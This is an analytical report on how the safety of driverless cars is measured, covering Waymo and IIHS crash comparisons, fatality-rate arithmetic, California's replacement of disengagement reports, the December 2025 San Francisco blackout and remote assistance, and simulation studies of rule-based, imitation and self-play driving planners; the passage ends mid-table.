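The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo accepts this. It says it is measuring the effect on roads as they are now, and that a separate rate for sober, attentive people can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results therefore provide little evidence about driving on rural highways or in snow.

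Some critics distrust the figures because they come from Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download the underlying data, and that reviewers at the publication Understanding AI have occasionally found errors in the reports. Outsiders can check how crashes were classified, but they can't check the mileage in the same way because only Waymo supplies it.

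The best independent check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narratives in the federal crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to police, whereas Waymo had raised the human count. Of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

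The results varied widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two sets of figures measure different things over different periods, and IIHS's include crashes that only damaged property. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

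A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has no occupants who could be injured, which lowers injury figures without any improvement in driving. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless crashes from all operators with police-reported human ones, using only crashes above a severity threshold. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Jang cautions that trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

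Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. A rough calculation supports this. If having people in every car raised Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion as in Jang's data, from 28 to 44, the rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark, or 59% below without the correction for under-reporting.

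Comparing crash rates between fleets in different cities can mislead, because the rates for human drivers also vary by city. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with serious injury or death is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a much higher rate of such crashes than New York City's existing for-hire cars, a claim that Andrew Miller calls wrong in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo's rate is also based on only about three crashes.

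### Tesla, Zoox and the missing mileage

The same calculation cannot be done for the other operators because IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox had ten. Zoox's crash rate would match the human rate if its cars had driven 2.5 million miles, and Waymo's if they had driven about eight million.

The public has even less evidence about Tesla's robotaxis. The service began in June 2025, and both independent comparisons stop at the end of 2024. Tesla also redacts details of the crashes it reports, including the narratives. Teoh and Jang both used narratives to work out what kind of crash had happened and whether anyone would have reported it, so a crash without one is much harder to include in this kind of study. The federal reports can show that a Tesla robotaxi crashed, but they cannot be used to calculate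 the fleet's crash rate, and without narratives they rarely show whether the software failed to detect something or chose badly.

Published narratives have gaps too. Jang used a language model to classify them and checked its answers against the other fields on the form. The model classified 18% of the crashes where an airbag opened as too minor to report to police, because the narratives never mentioned the airbag. The operator's wording also affected which vehicle seemed to have hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the company's text.

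Even the tick-box fields are misleading, because companies fill them in differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because operators tow robotaxis that can't resume driving, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party did.

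Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, attribute such problems to the purpose of the data. NHTSA collects crash reports to find defects, and reports that serve this purpose well may still be useless for ranking companies. They want anyone making a comparison to state in advance the ability being measured, the exposure and the conditions. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also reports that there is no common measure. Teoh and colleagues add that reading narratives by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

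### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to report a separate rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, set out the difficulty in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance must fall to 5%:

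*m* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fell just short of this, and its cars will have passed 275 million within a couple of weeks. At the human rate, that distance would bring about three deaths. But the figure of 275 million holds only if there are no deaths at all, and each one raises the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show the fleet is no worse |
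|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's published results combine deaths with serious injuries, so the roughly three crashes in that category may include fatal ones. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. The national death rate is also a crude standard for a fleet on city streets, because it covers rural roads and freeways. It counts people killed, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. A vehicle rate would count a fatal crash involving two cars twice.

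In *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman told The New Republic that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, and a fleet could have as many as five and still show a lower rate. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written soon after the utility pole crash of May 2024, Koopman thought the company might need 20 years without a death at the rate it was then driving. Waymo has since grown, and it covered most of that distance in about two years.

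Serious injuries are common enough to give an answer sooner. The human benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with serious injury or death over Waymo's mileage, and the fleet had about three. A count that small is consistent with a true rate of up to roughly nine such crashes over the same distance, which is still far below the human rate.

### Twelve citations and no crash

The same arithmetic gives a rate for the school bus defect, in which the software ranked getting out of the way above waiting. The recall notice filed with NHTSA lists 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, a little over seven weeks. NHTSA reported that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the rate was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 0.7 million miles to one per 2.3 million.

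At its average injury rate, Waymo's fleet would have had about ten injury crashes over those 14 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 54. So its cars were probably preventing dozens of injury crashes while receiving school bus citations about as often as they were in injury crashes. None of the 12 citations involved a collision.

Citations per mile understate the problem because police didn't see every violation and most miles include no school bus. If a car meets a stopped bus once every 5,000 miles (an invented figure), the fleet met about 2,900 of them in those weeks and received a citation at one in 240. The rate per encounter is better evidence of the car's priorities, but calculating it requires the encounter counts that NHTSA has requested.

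A rise in crashes could have gone unnoticed too. Waymo pools the results of all its software releases, and the weeks when the faulty release was in use account for about 5% of its miles. If the injury rate had doubled in those weeks, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Waymo says that pooling is normal in safety research and that shorter periods give less certain results. Both points are fair, but a pooled total is still a poor way to detect a newly introduced defect.

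Twelve passes without a crash also don't prove that passing the buses was safe, since that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash risk as high as 22% per pass. The real risk was surely much lower. Waymo points out in the notice that the sensors meant to detect children and avoid collisions were still working as its cars passed.

### Whether lower average harm is enough

Supporters of wider deployment give most weight to the injuries prevented. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who leads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. On this view,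 preventing hundreds of injuries matters more than a handful of harmless violations.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the objection that a company whose experimental cancer drug injures someone can't escape regulation by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both this objection and the argument it opposes compelling. The drug analogy is useful because a favourable average doesn't excuse a company from investigating particular harms. It is weaker as a case against deployment, because regulators do approve drugs that injure some patients when the overall benefit is large enough. Patients also agree to take part in a trial, unlike a child who encounters an automated car when getting off a bus.

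Obeying traffic law can matter even when nobody is injured, because other people rely on it. A child may cross in front of a school bus without looking, since traffic is supposed to have stopped. If cars sometimes drive on, families have to behave differently even in a year when nobody gets hit, and crash counts don't include that burden. Predictability has a similar value in ordinary traffic. Cars that braked unpredictably would probably be hit from behind more often, so the crash data give some reassurance here. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars.

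An average can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. Suppose that over some distance human drivers injure 98 adults and two children, while an automated fleet injures ten adults and ten children. Total injuries fall by 80%, but the risk to children rises fivefold. Waymo's record shows no such increase for the groups it reports, as injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But the record doesn't separate children from adults, or streets near schools from other streets.

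This dispute arose in Austin when the school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times and the company refused. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles for its cars there and 3.25 for human drivers. At those rates, a suspension that moved 100,000 miles of trips to human drivers (an invented figure) would have caused about 0.27 extra injury crashes. Someone who cares only about average harm would weigh that against the risk to children near school buses and might reasonably keep the cars running. The district could reply that IIHS found no advantage for Waymo's cars in Austin, though its data covered few miles, and that children at the bus stop shouldn't bear an extra risk to make traffic elsewhere safer.

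Neither Waymo nor its regulator has treated average performance as decisive. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation with no crashes on file. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on a recall. Waymo also says that its crash comparisons aren't meant to establish what level of safety is acceptable, and that it judges this before each release using separate tests and criteria.

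## Disengagement reports, stalled cars and requests for remote help

A company that tests a dozen cars may go a year without an injury crash, so crash counts provide little information about its software. For more than a decade California also collected reports of a more frequent event, the disengagement, in which the automated mode is switched off. In 2026 the state replaced those reports with other measures, including one for cars that stop and can't continue.

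### What counted as a disengagement

The old rule covered only technical failures and takeovers that safety required, so a takeover to park for lunch did not have to be reported. But a driver who took over because a cyclist looked unsteady never found out whether the car would have coped, and the company had to decide whether to report the takeover. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

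The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than nine million test miles in California. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports are not designed to compare companies. The reports also leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial driverless service, so they exclude most of Waymo's driving there.

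| Company | Miles per disengagement | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5,600 (2017) | 11,000 (2018) |
| Apple | 1 (2018) | 118 (2019) |
| Zoox | About 1,700 (2018) | About 1,700 (2019) |
| Nuro | 2,044 (2024) | 646 (2025) |

Claims Journal (2020) reported that Apple cut its test miles sharply in the same year that its miles per disengagement rose a hundredfold. The figures for Nuro, which is developing robotaxis with Uber, come from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes Uber's plans. The fall in Nuro's miles per disengagement in 2025 may be due to worse software, harder streets or more cautious test drivers.

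### How the figure can improve without safer software

Suppose a car needs an intervention once every 500 miles in the city and once every 4,000 miles on motorways, and the company drives 20,000 test miles a year.

| Testing | City miles | Motorway miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the city | 16,000 | 4,000 | 33 | 606 |
| Mostly on motorways | 4,000 | 16,000 | 12 | 1,667 |
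| Mostly on motorways, with drivers told to intervene half as often | 4,000 | 16,000 | 6 | 3,333 |

The software is identical in every row. The first improvement comes entirely from easier roads. The second comes from drivers waiting to see what happens in six situations where they would previously have taken over. If the car handles five of them and hits something in the sixth, the company's score still doubles that year.

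Once investors and journalists rank companies by this number, each company has a reason to make both changes. A company that sends its cars to the hardest junctions with nervous drivers will probably rank lower, even though it learns more.

### What California requires instead

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 that dropped disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* gives the reason for dropping them, which is that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, even routine ones, which is broader than the rule's own definition. If companies also disagreed about which deactivations to report, their figures were even less comparable.

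| New report | What counts | Which driving it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment with a driver |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs retrieval or a human to drive it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Braking at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
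| Mileage | All miles driven | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | The same crashes as in the federal order | Testing and deployment |
| Police notices | An officer observes an apparent traffic violation | Testing and deployment |

Some provisions took effect at once and others followed over several months, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Police have been able to issue notices since 1 July 2026 (Inside Global Tech). The notices carry no set penalty, and the company itself must forward them to the department.

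The new system-failure report may reveal less about objectives than the disengagement report did. If a test driver braked because the car was about to pass a stopped school bus, the old rule required a report, since safe driving depended on the intervention. Under the new rule, the company could argue that it had nothing to report because the software ran as its engineers had built it. In a specification failure, the software often works as built but does the wrong thing. The department wanted a measure of reliability, and a car with such software can still be very reliable.

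California's DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or weather conditions, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

### Stopped cars and emergency crews

Many automated cars stop when the software can't interpret a situation. This is often safe, but a stopped car can block the people behind it. In June 2022 a driverless Cruise car went through a stop sign towards a fire engine and stopped in the middle of the junction. The engine got past, but the San Francisco Fire Department noted in its report that the car's position would have been unsafe if several units had been responding.

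By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had written about 55 reports of automated cars entering fire and emergency scenes, most of them since May. In June it stopped filing them as "Unusual Occurrence" reports and renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" (Mission Local, 2023). The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". In a recording broadcast by KALW (2023), a police officer describes a Waymo car inching towards a hose that firefighters had just filled with water.

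The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported almost 600 unexpected stops of all kinds since driverless service began. City officials thought this was probably a fraction of the total, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose their own counts.

Firefighters could describe what a car did but not what its software had detected. The car near the water line may not have recognised a hose, which would be a perception failure. The Cruise car may have detected the engine and applied a rule to stop for emergency vehicles, wherever it was. That would be a specification failure, because people want drivers to clear the way, and stopping is only one way to do that.

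### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new.

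According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

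Between noon and 11 p.m. the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any point, so many must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

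Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Under California's new definition, these stops would not count as immobilisations, so a repeat of that evening might produce only about 60 reports. The Public Utilities Commission's measure is broader and covers any stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The commission introduced this measure in a 2024 decision and had not required detailed reports of such stops before then.

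The delays affected emergency services. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered them. The cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its filing to the commission, Waymo declined to speculate about first responders' experience and mentioned only two cars that responders had moved by hand.

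Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars apparently worked as their engineers intended, but that meant waiting at the junction until someone answered, however long that took, which was a specification failure. The software had recognised the dark signals in most cases, but it had no rule for when blocking the junction became worse than driving on without confirmation or finding somewhere to park.

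Waymo's engineers knew that cars should keep out of the way. The software gave that aim too much weight in the school bus defect, where cars left when they should have waited, and too little at the dark signals.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car stopped in an active lane should not count as having reached a minimal risk condition. If a car pauses there to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4.

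### Why the queue grew

A request for confirmation delays one car very little when remote workers are free. When hundreds of cars send requests at once, each car's delay depends on all the others. Suppose *N* cars each drive for *D* minutes between requests, and the workers can answer at most *C* requests a minute. If each car then waits *W* minutes, the fleet makes *N*/(*D* + *W*) requests a minute. This can't stay above *C*, so once every worker is busy:

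*W* = *N*/*C* − *D*

The table uses invented figures: 50 workers who take half a minute per answer (*C* = 100), and four minutes of driving between requests.

| Cars in the area | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 200 | About half a minute |
| 400 | About half a minute |
| 600 | 2 minutes |
| 800 | 4 minutes |

Doubling the number of cars from 400 to 800 makes the wait eight times as long, although each car follows the same rule. Engineers who tested the rule with one car or in a small outage would have found that it worked well, and Waymo said the rule had been effective in smaller outages.

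Companies can plan staffing around an average when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. But a power cut gives the whole fleet the same reason to need help at the same time. Similarly, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same oddly towed pickup within minutes of each other.

The formula also leaves out how delays in the real queue could cause further delays. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering one car's request might not free it until the car in front moved. Before Waymo gave its explanation, he suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone.

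Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. This is sensible, since a dark signal is much easier to interpret when the whole district is known to have no power. But police were directing traffic at some junctions that evening, and a car that crosses with less hesitation still has to detect an officer.

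### How remote assistance works

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote workers, and the system assigns it to one trained in that type of request. The worker looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software may then use or reject the advice, and the worker returns to the pool. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a way round an obstacle. The worker doesn't steer or brake, and Waymo says remote help isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

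Seven companies, including the driverless lorry maker Aurora (2026), answered questions from Senator Markey about this work in early 2026. The table combines their letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the one-way travel time of a signal.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
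|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool never used outside training | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | Up to 333 ms |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
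| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

Markey's office criticises the longer delays and Waymo's use of staff abroad who hold only a local driving licence. Signal delay matters much more when someone is steering remotely than when they are answering a query from a stationary car. A two-minute stop in San Francisco lasted 480 times as long as the signal delay to the Philippines. The number of available workers probably mattered far more that evening than their location, and Waymo told city supervisors that location had played no part.

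All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, but Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit for its cars. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, which drives about four million miles a week. Those workers provide 11,760 hours a week, so the average can't exceed 10.6 seconds of human attention per mile. If each request took 30 seconds, the cars could receive help at most about once every three miles. The true rate must be lower, since workers are sometimes idle, but the limit is too high to show how independent the cars are.

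Waymo argues that the number of requests isn't a useful measure of its software, because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before anyone answers. Requests at dark signals were evidently different, since Waymo told the commission that cars wait until a worker has dealt with the request.

Remote workers can help a car with an unusual road closure or a blocked lane, but only if the connection works and someone is free. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, said that firefighters couldn't always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they did, remote staff sometimes couldn't move the car (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)). Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.

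The companies say their software will reject unsafe advice. This is plausible when the advice would send a car into a cyclist its sensors can detect. The safeguard is weaker when the car has requested help because its software can't answer the question itself, as when the remote worker gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

### Requesting help too often or too rarely

The right threshold for requesting help depends on how long the answer will take. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points on average for going when it isn't safe, and 10 points for each minute spent blocking a junction. A half-minute wait adds 5 points, so if remote workers always answer correctly, a request is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 2,000. A ten-minute wait adds 100 points, which raises the threshold to one in 100.

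A car with a fixed threshold therefore relies on an assumption about waiting times, and that assumption was wrong during the power cut. Lowering the threshold to suit short waits would also produce more requests and so lengthen the waits.

However, few people would want a car to take twenty times the risk because a call centre was busy. The calculation gives that result because it includes only two choices, waiting at the junction or crossing it. Waymo could also have routed cars around the blackout or parked them before the queue formed. It did park them, but nearly an hour after requests began to surge. City departments have asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices directly to its software, but at a hearing in March 2026 a company representative would not commit to this.

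If a car requests help too rarely, nobody checks the decisions its software gets wrong while rating the situation as clear. The Waymo cars that drove past closure signs in Phoenix had not recognised them, so the signs triggered no requests for help.

### Errors that produce no request

Engineers can use requests for help to identify situations in which their software is uncertain. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share fell to about 6%. Such a large drop suggests that the requests had pointed to a real weakness, although a share can also fall because other kinds of request have increased.

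A fall in the number of requests for remote help is harder to interpret. Suppose two versions of the software each encounter 1,000 ambiguous scenes, and remote workers always answer correctly.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 100 | 20 |
| Decisions made without help | 900 | 980 |
| Wrong decisions among those | 2 | 10 |

Version B looks more capable in a record of requests for help and would block fewer junctions, but it makes five times as many mistakes. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially, which could reflect better software, a higher threshold for requesting help, or both.

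To tell these apart, someone would have to check a sample of the decisions that cars made without help. California's new police notices provide a little of this checking, since an officer can report a car that ran a red light without hesitating. But they cover only violations an officer happens to see.

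## Experiments comparing rule-based and learned driving planners

Researchers can isolate the effect of the planner in simulation, which they can't do with Tesla's road record, by running a rule-based planner and a learned one in the same scenes with the same information. Many of these experiments also give both planners the exact position of every car and pedestrian, which rules out perception failures.

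### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recorded drive while the planner outputs the path it would take at each moment. The score depends on how close these paths are to the human driver's. The planner never moves the car, so its mistakes don't affect the rest of the drive. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the simulated car, and each decision changes the situation it faces next.

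The two tests can rank the same planners in opposite orders. Suppose a recorded driver moved into the left lane of an empty road. A planner that stays in the right lane, 3.5 metres away, drives safely but has a large open-loop error. A planner can also stay within 20 centimetres of a driver's path and still clip a parked car. Small errors also accumulate in a closed loop.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, measured this disagreement on nuPlan, a benchmark drawn from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Their test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. All scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe time gap. Causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces a scene's score to zero. Other cars either replay their recorded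 movements or respond to the car under test.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, responsive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, with no information about other traffic | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
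| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM is a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead. It has the car accelerate unless it is near its target speed or too close to the vehicle in front. IDM beat every learned planner in closed-loop tests. PDM-Closed extends it by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates four seconds of each of the 15 resulting paths, with everyone else moving at a constant velocity, and picks the path with the highest score.

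A hybrid of PDM-Closed and a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The learned component changed only the part of the plan beyond the first two seconds, and the simulated car's controller never used that part. In the final version, the learned component doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without affecting how the car drove. When it could alter the whole plan, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

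The responsive traffic also follows IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that this may give IDM planners an unfair advantage. That advantage can't explain the whole result, because PDM-Closed led by just as much when other cars replayed recorded movements. More concerning, PDM-Closed chooses its paths with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own. It also scored higher than the human driver's path in responsive traffic, partly because the simulated controller sometimes drifted off that path. Its score of 92 is therefore not evidence that it drives better than a human.

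### Causal confusion in imitation

An imitator can also fail because it relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right action, a problem known as causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings almost perfectly, but when the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking.

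A policy can go wrong in the same way by relying on its own recent motion. Suppose a driver brakes once, for five seconds, in a one-minute recording of 600 frames. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only in the two frames where the braking begins and ends. It matches the driver in about 99.7% of frames but would never start braking by itself.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving an imitator more information can therefore make it perform worse. Dauner and colleagues observed a similar effect. When they gave a small network the last two seconds of its own motion as well as its current state, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and its closed-loop score in responsive traffic fell from 51 to 38. They don't attribute the drop to causal confusion, and it disappeared once the network also received the route.

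Causal confusion is a specification failure, because the training didn't distinguish the reason for an action from something that usually accompanies it. More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily help. De Haan and colleagues instead let the learner try actions or ask an expert what to do, which can reveal that the brake light on the dashboard doesn't cause the braking.

### Adding a reward for safety

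Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with a reward for safety. Most of the researchers worked at Waymo, and they used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a policy π to maximise:

E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*R*] + *λ* E[log π(*a* | *s*)]

The first term is the total reward *R* that the policy can expect, with later rewards counting slightly less because *γ* is below 1. The second term is larger when the policy gives a high probability to the action *a* that the human driver took in situation *s*. The weight *λ* sets how much imitation counts. The reward is zero until the car comes within a metre of another road user or the road edge, and then it falls steadily as the distance shrinks. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, the penalty is 0.6.

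To find difficult scenes, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss when one of Waymo's planners drove them. The table shows how often each policy, trained on the hardest 10% of scenes, hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
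| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method had 38% fewer failures in the hardest scenes than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it had no advantage over closed-loop imitation, and it covered less distance. These results are roughly consistent with human examples being sufficient for ordinary driving but too scarce in dangerous situations.

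Lu and colleagues also compared the kinds of failure, examining 40 from the combined policy and 40 from closed-loop imitation. Side-swipes, direct collisions and road departures made up 32 of the imitation failures and 17 of the combined policy's. Seven of the combined policy's failures, and none of imitation's, came from entering the wrong lane or merging badly. The reward covered distance from objects and road edges but not traffic rules, which the policy could learn only by imitation. The sample is small, but it suggests that the reward reduced the failures it penalised and may have made another kind more common.

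### Self-play and its private conventions

In self-play, copies of one policy learn by driving among each other. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The reward covered reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each copy received different weights on these terms, so some drove cautiously and others would run red lights.

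The policy beat the best specialised planners of the time on three benchmarks, including nuPlan. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes built from Waymo's recordings. The researchers judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, the car was already touching something when the scene began, or simulated traffic swerved into it.

In a separate simulation, the policy travelled more than three million kilometres between incidents. This figure isn't comparable to the American drivers' average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, because every other road user in the simulation was a copy of the same policy, set to prioritise safety.

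In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play with fixed reward weights, then tested them among other kinds of traffic. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was at least ten times higher among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). More training didn't steadily close the gap. They credit the Apple system's random reward weights with making its policy more robust.

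Sisask and colleagues found a convention of this kind in the policies they trained for Tartu. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and another behind a stop line on a side road. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. This convention works when both cars run the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect to go first. The reward contained nothing about right of way, so this is a specification failure, and it can't be found by counting collisions.

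Human data may help to correct such conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) gives self-play policies a second reward for matching a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, for a policy trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the at-fault collision rate among IDM traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 50,000 maps without human data lowered the rate to 3.8%, so more varied roads reduced collisions much more than human data did.

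### Where rules and learning generalise

Distelzweig and colleagues also compared planners based on rules, imitation and self-play in the same scenes. They selected 1,000 Waymo recordings at random and another 1,000 with many interactions, such as merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic. The table gives scores out of 100 in traffic that mixed aggressive, normal and cautious drivers.

| Planner | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
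|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 61 | 25 |
| SMART (imitation) | 46 | 30 |
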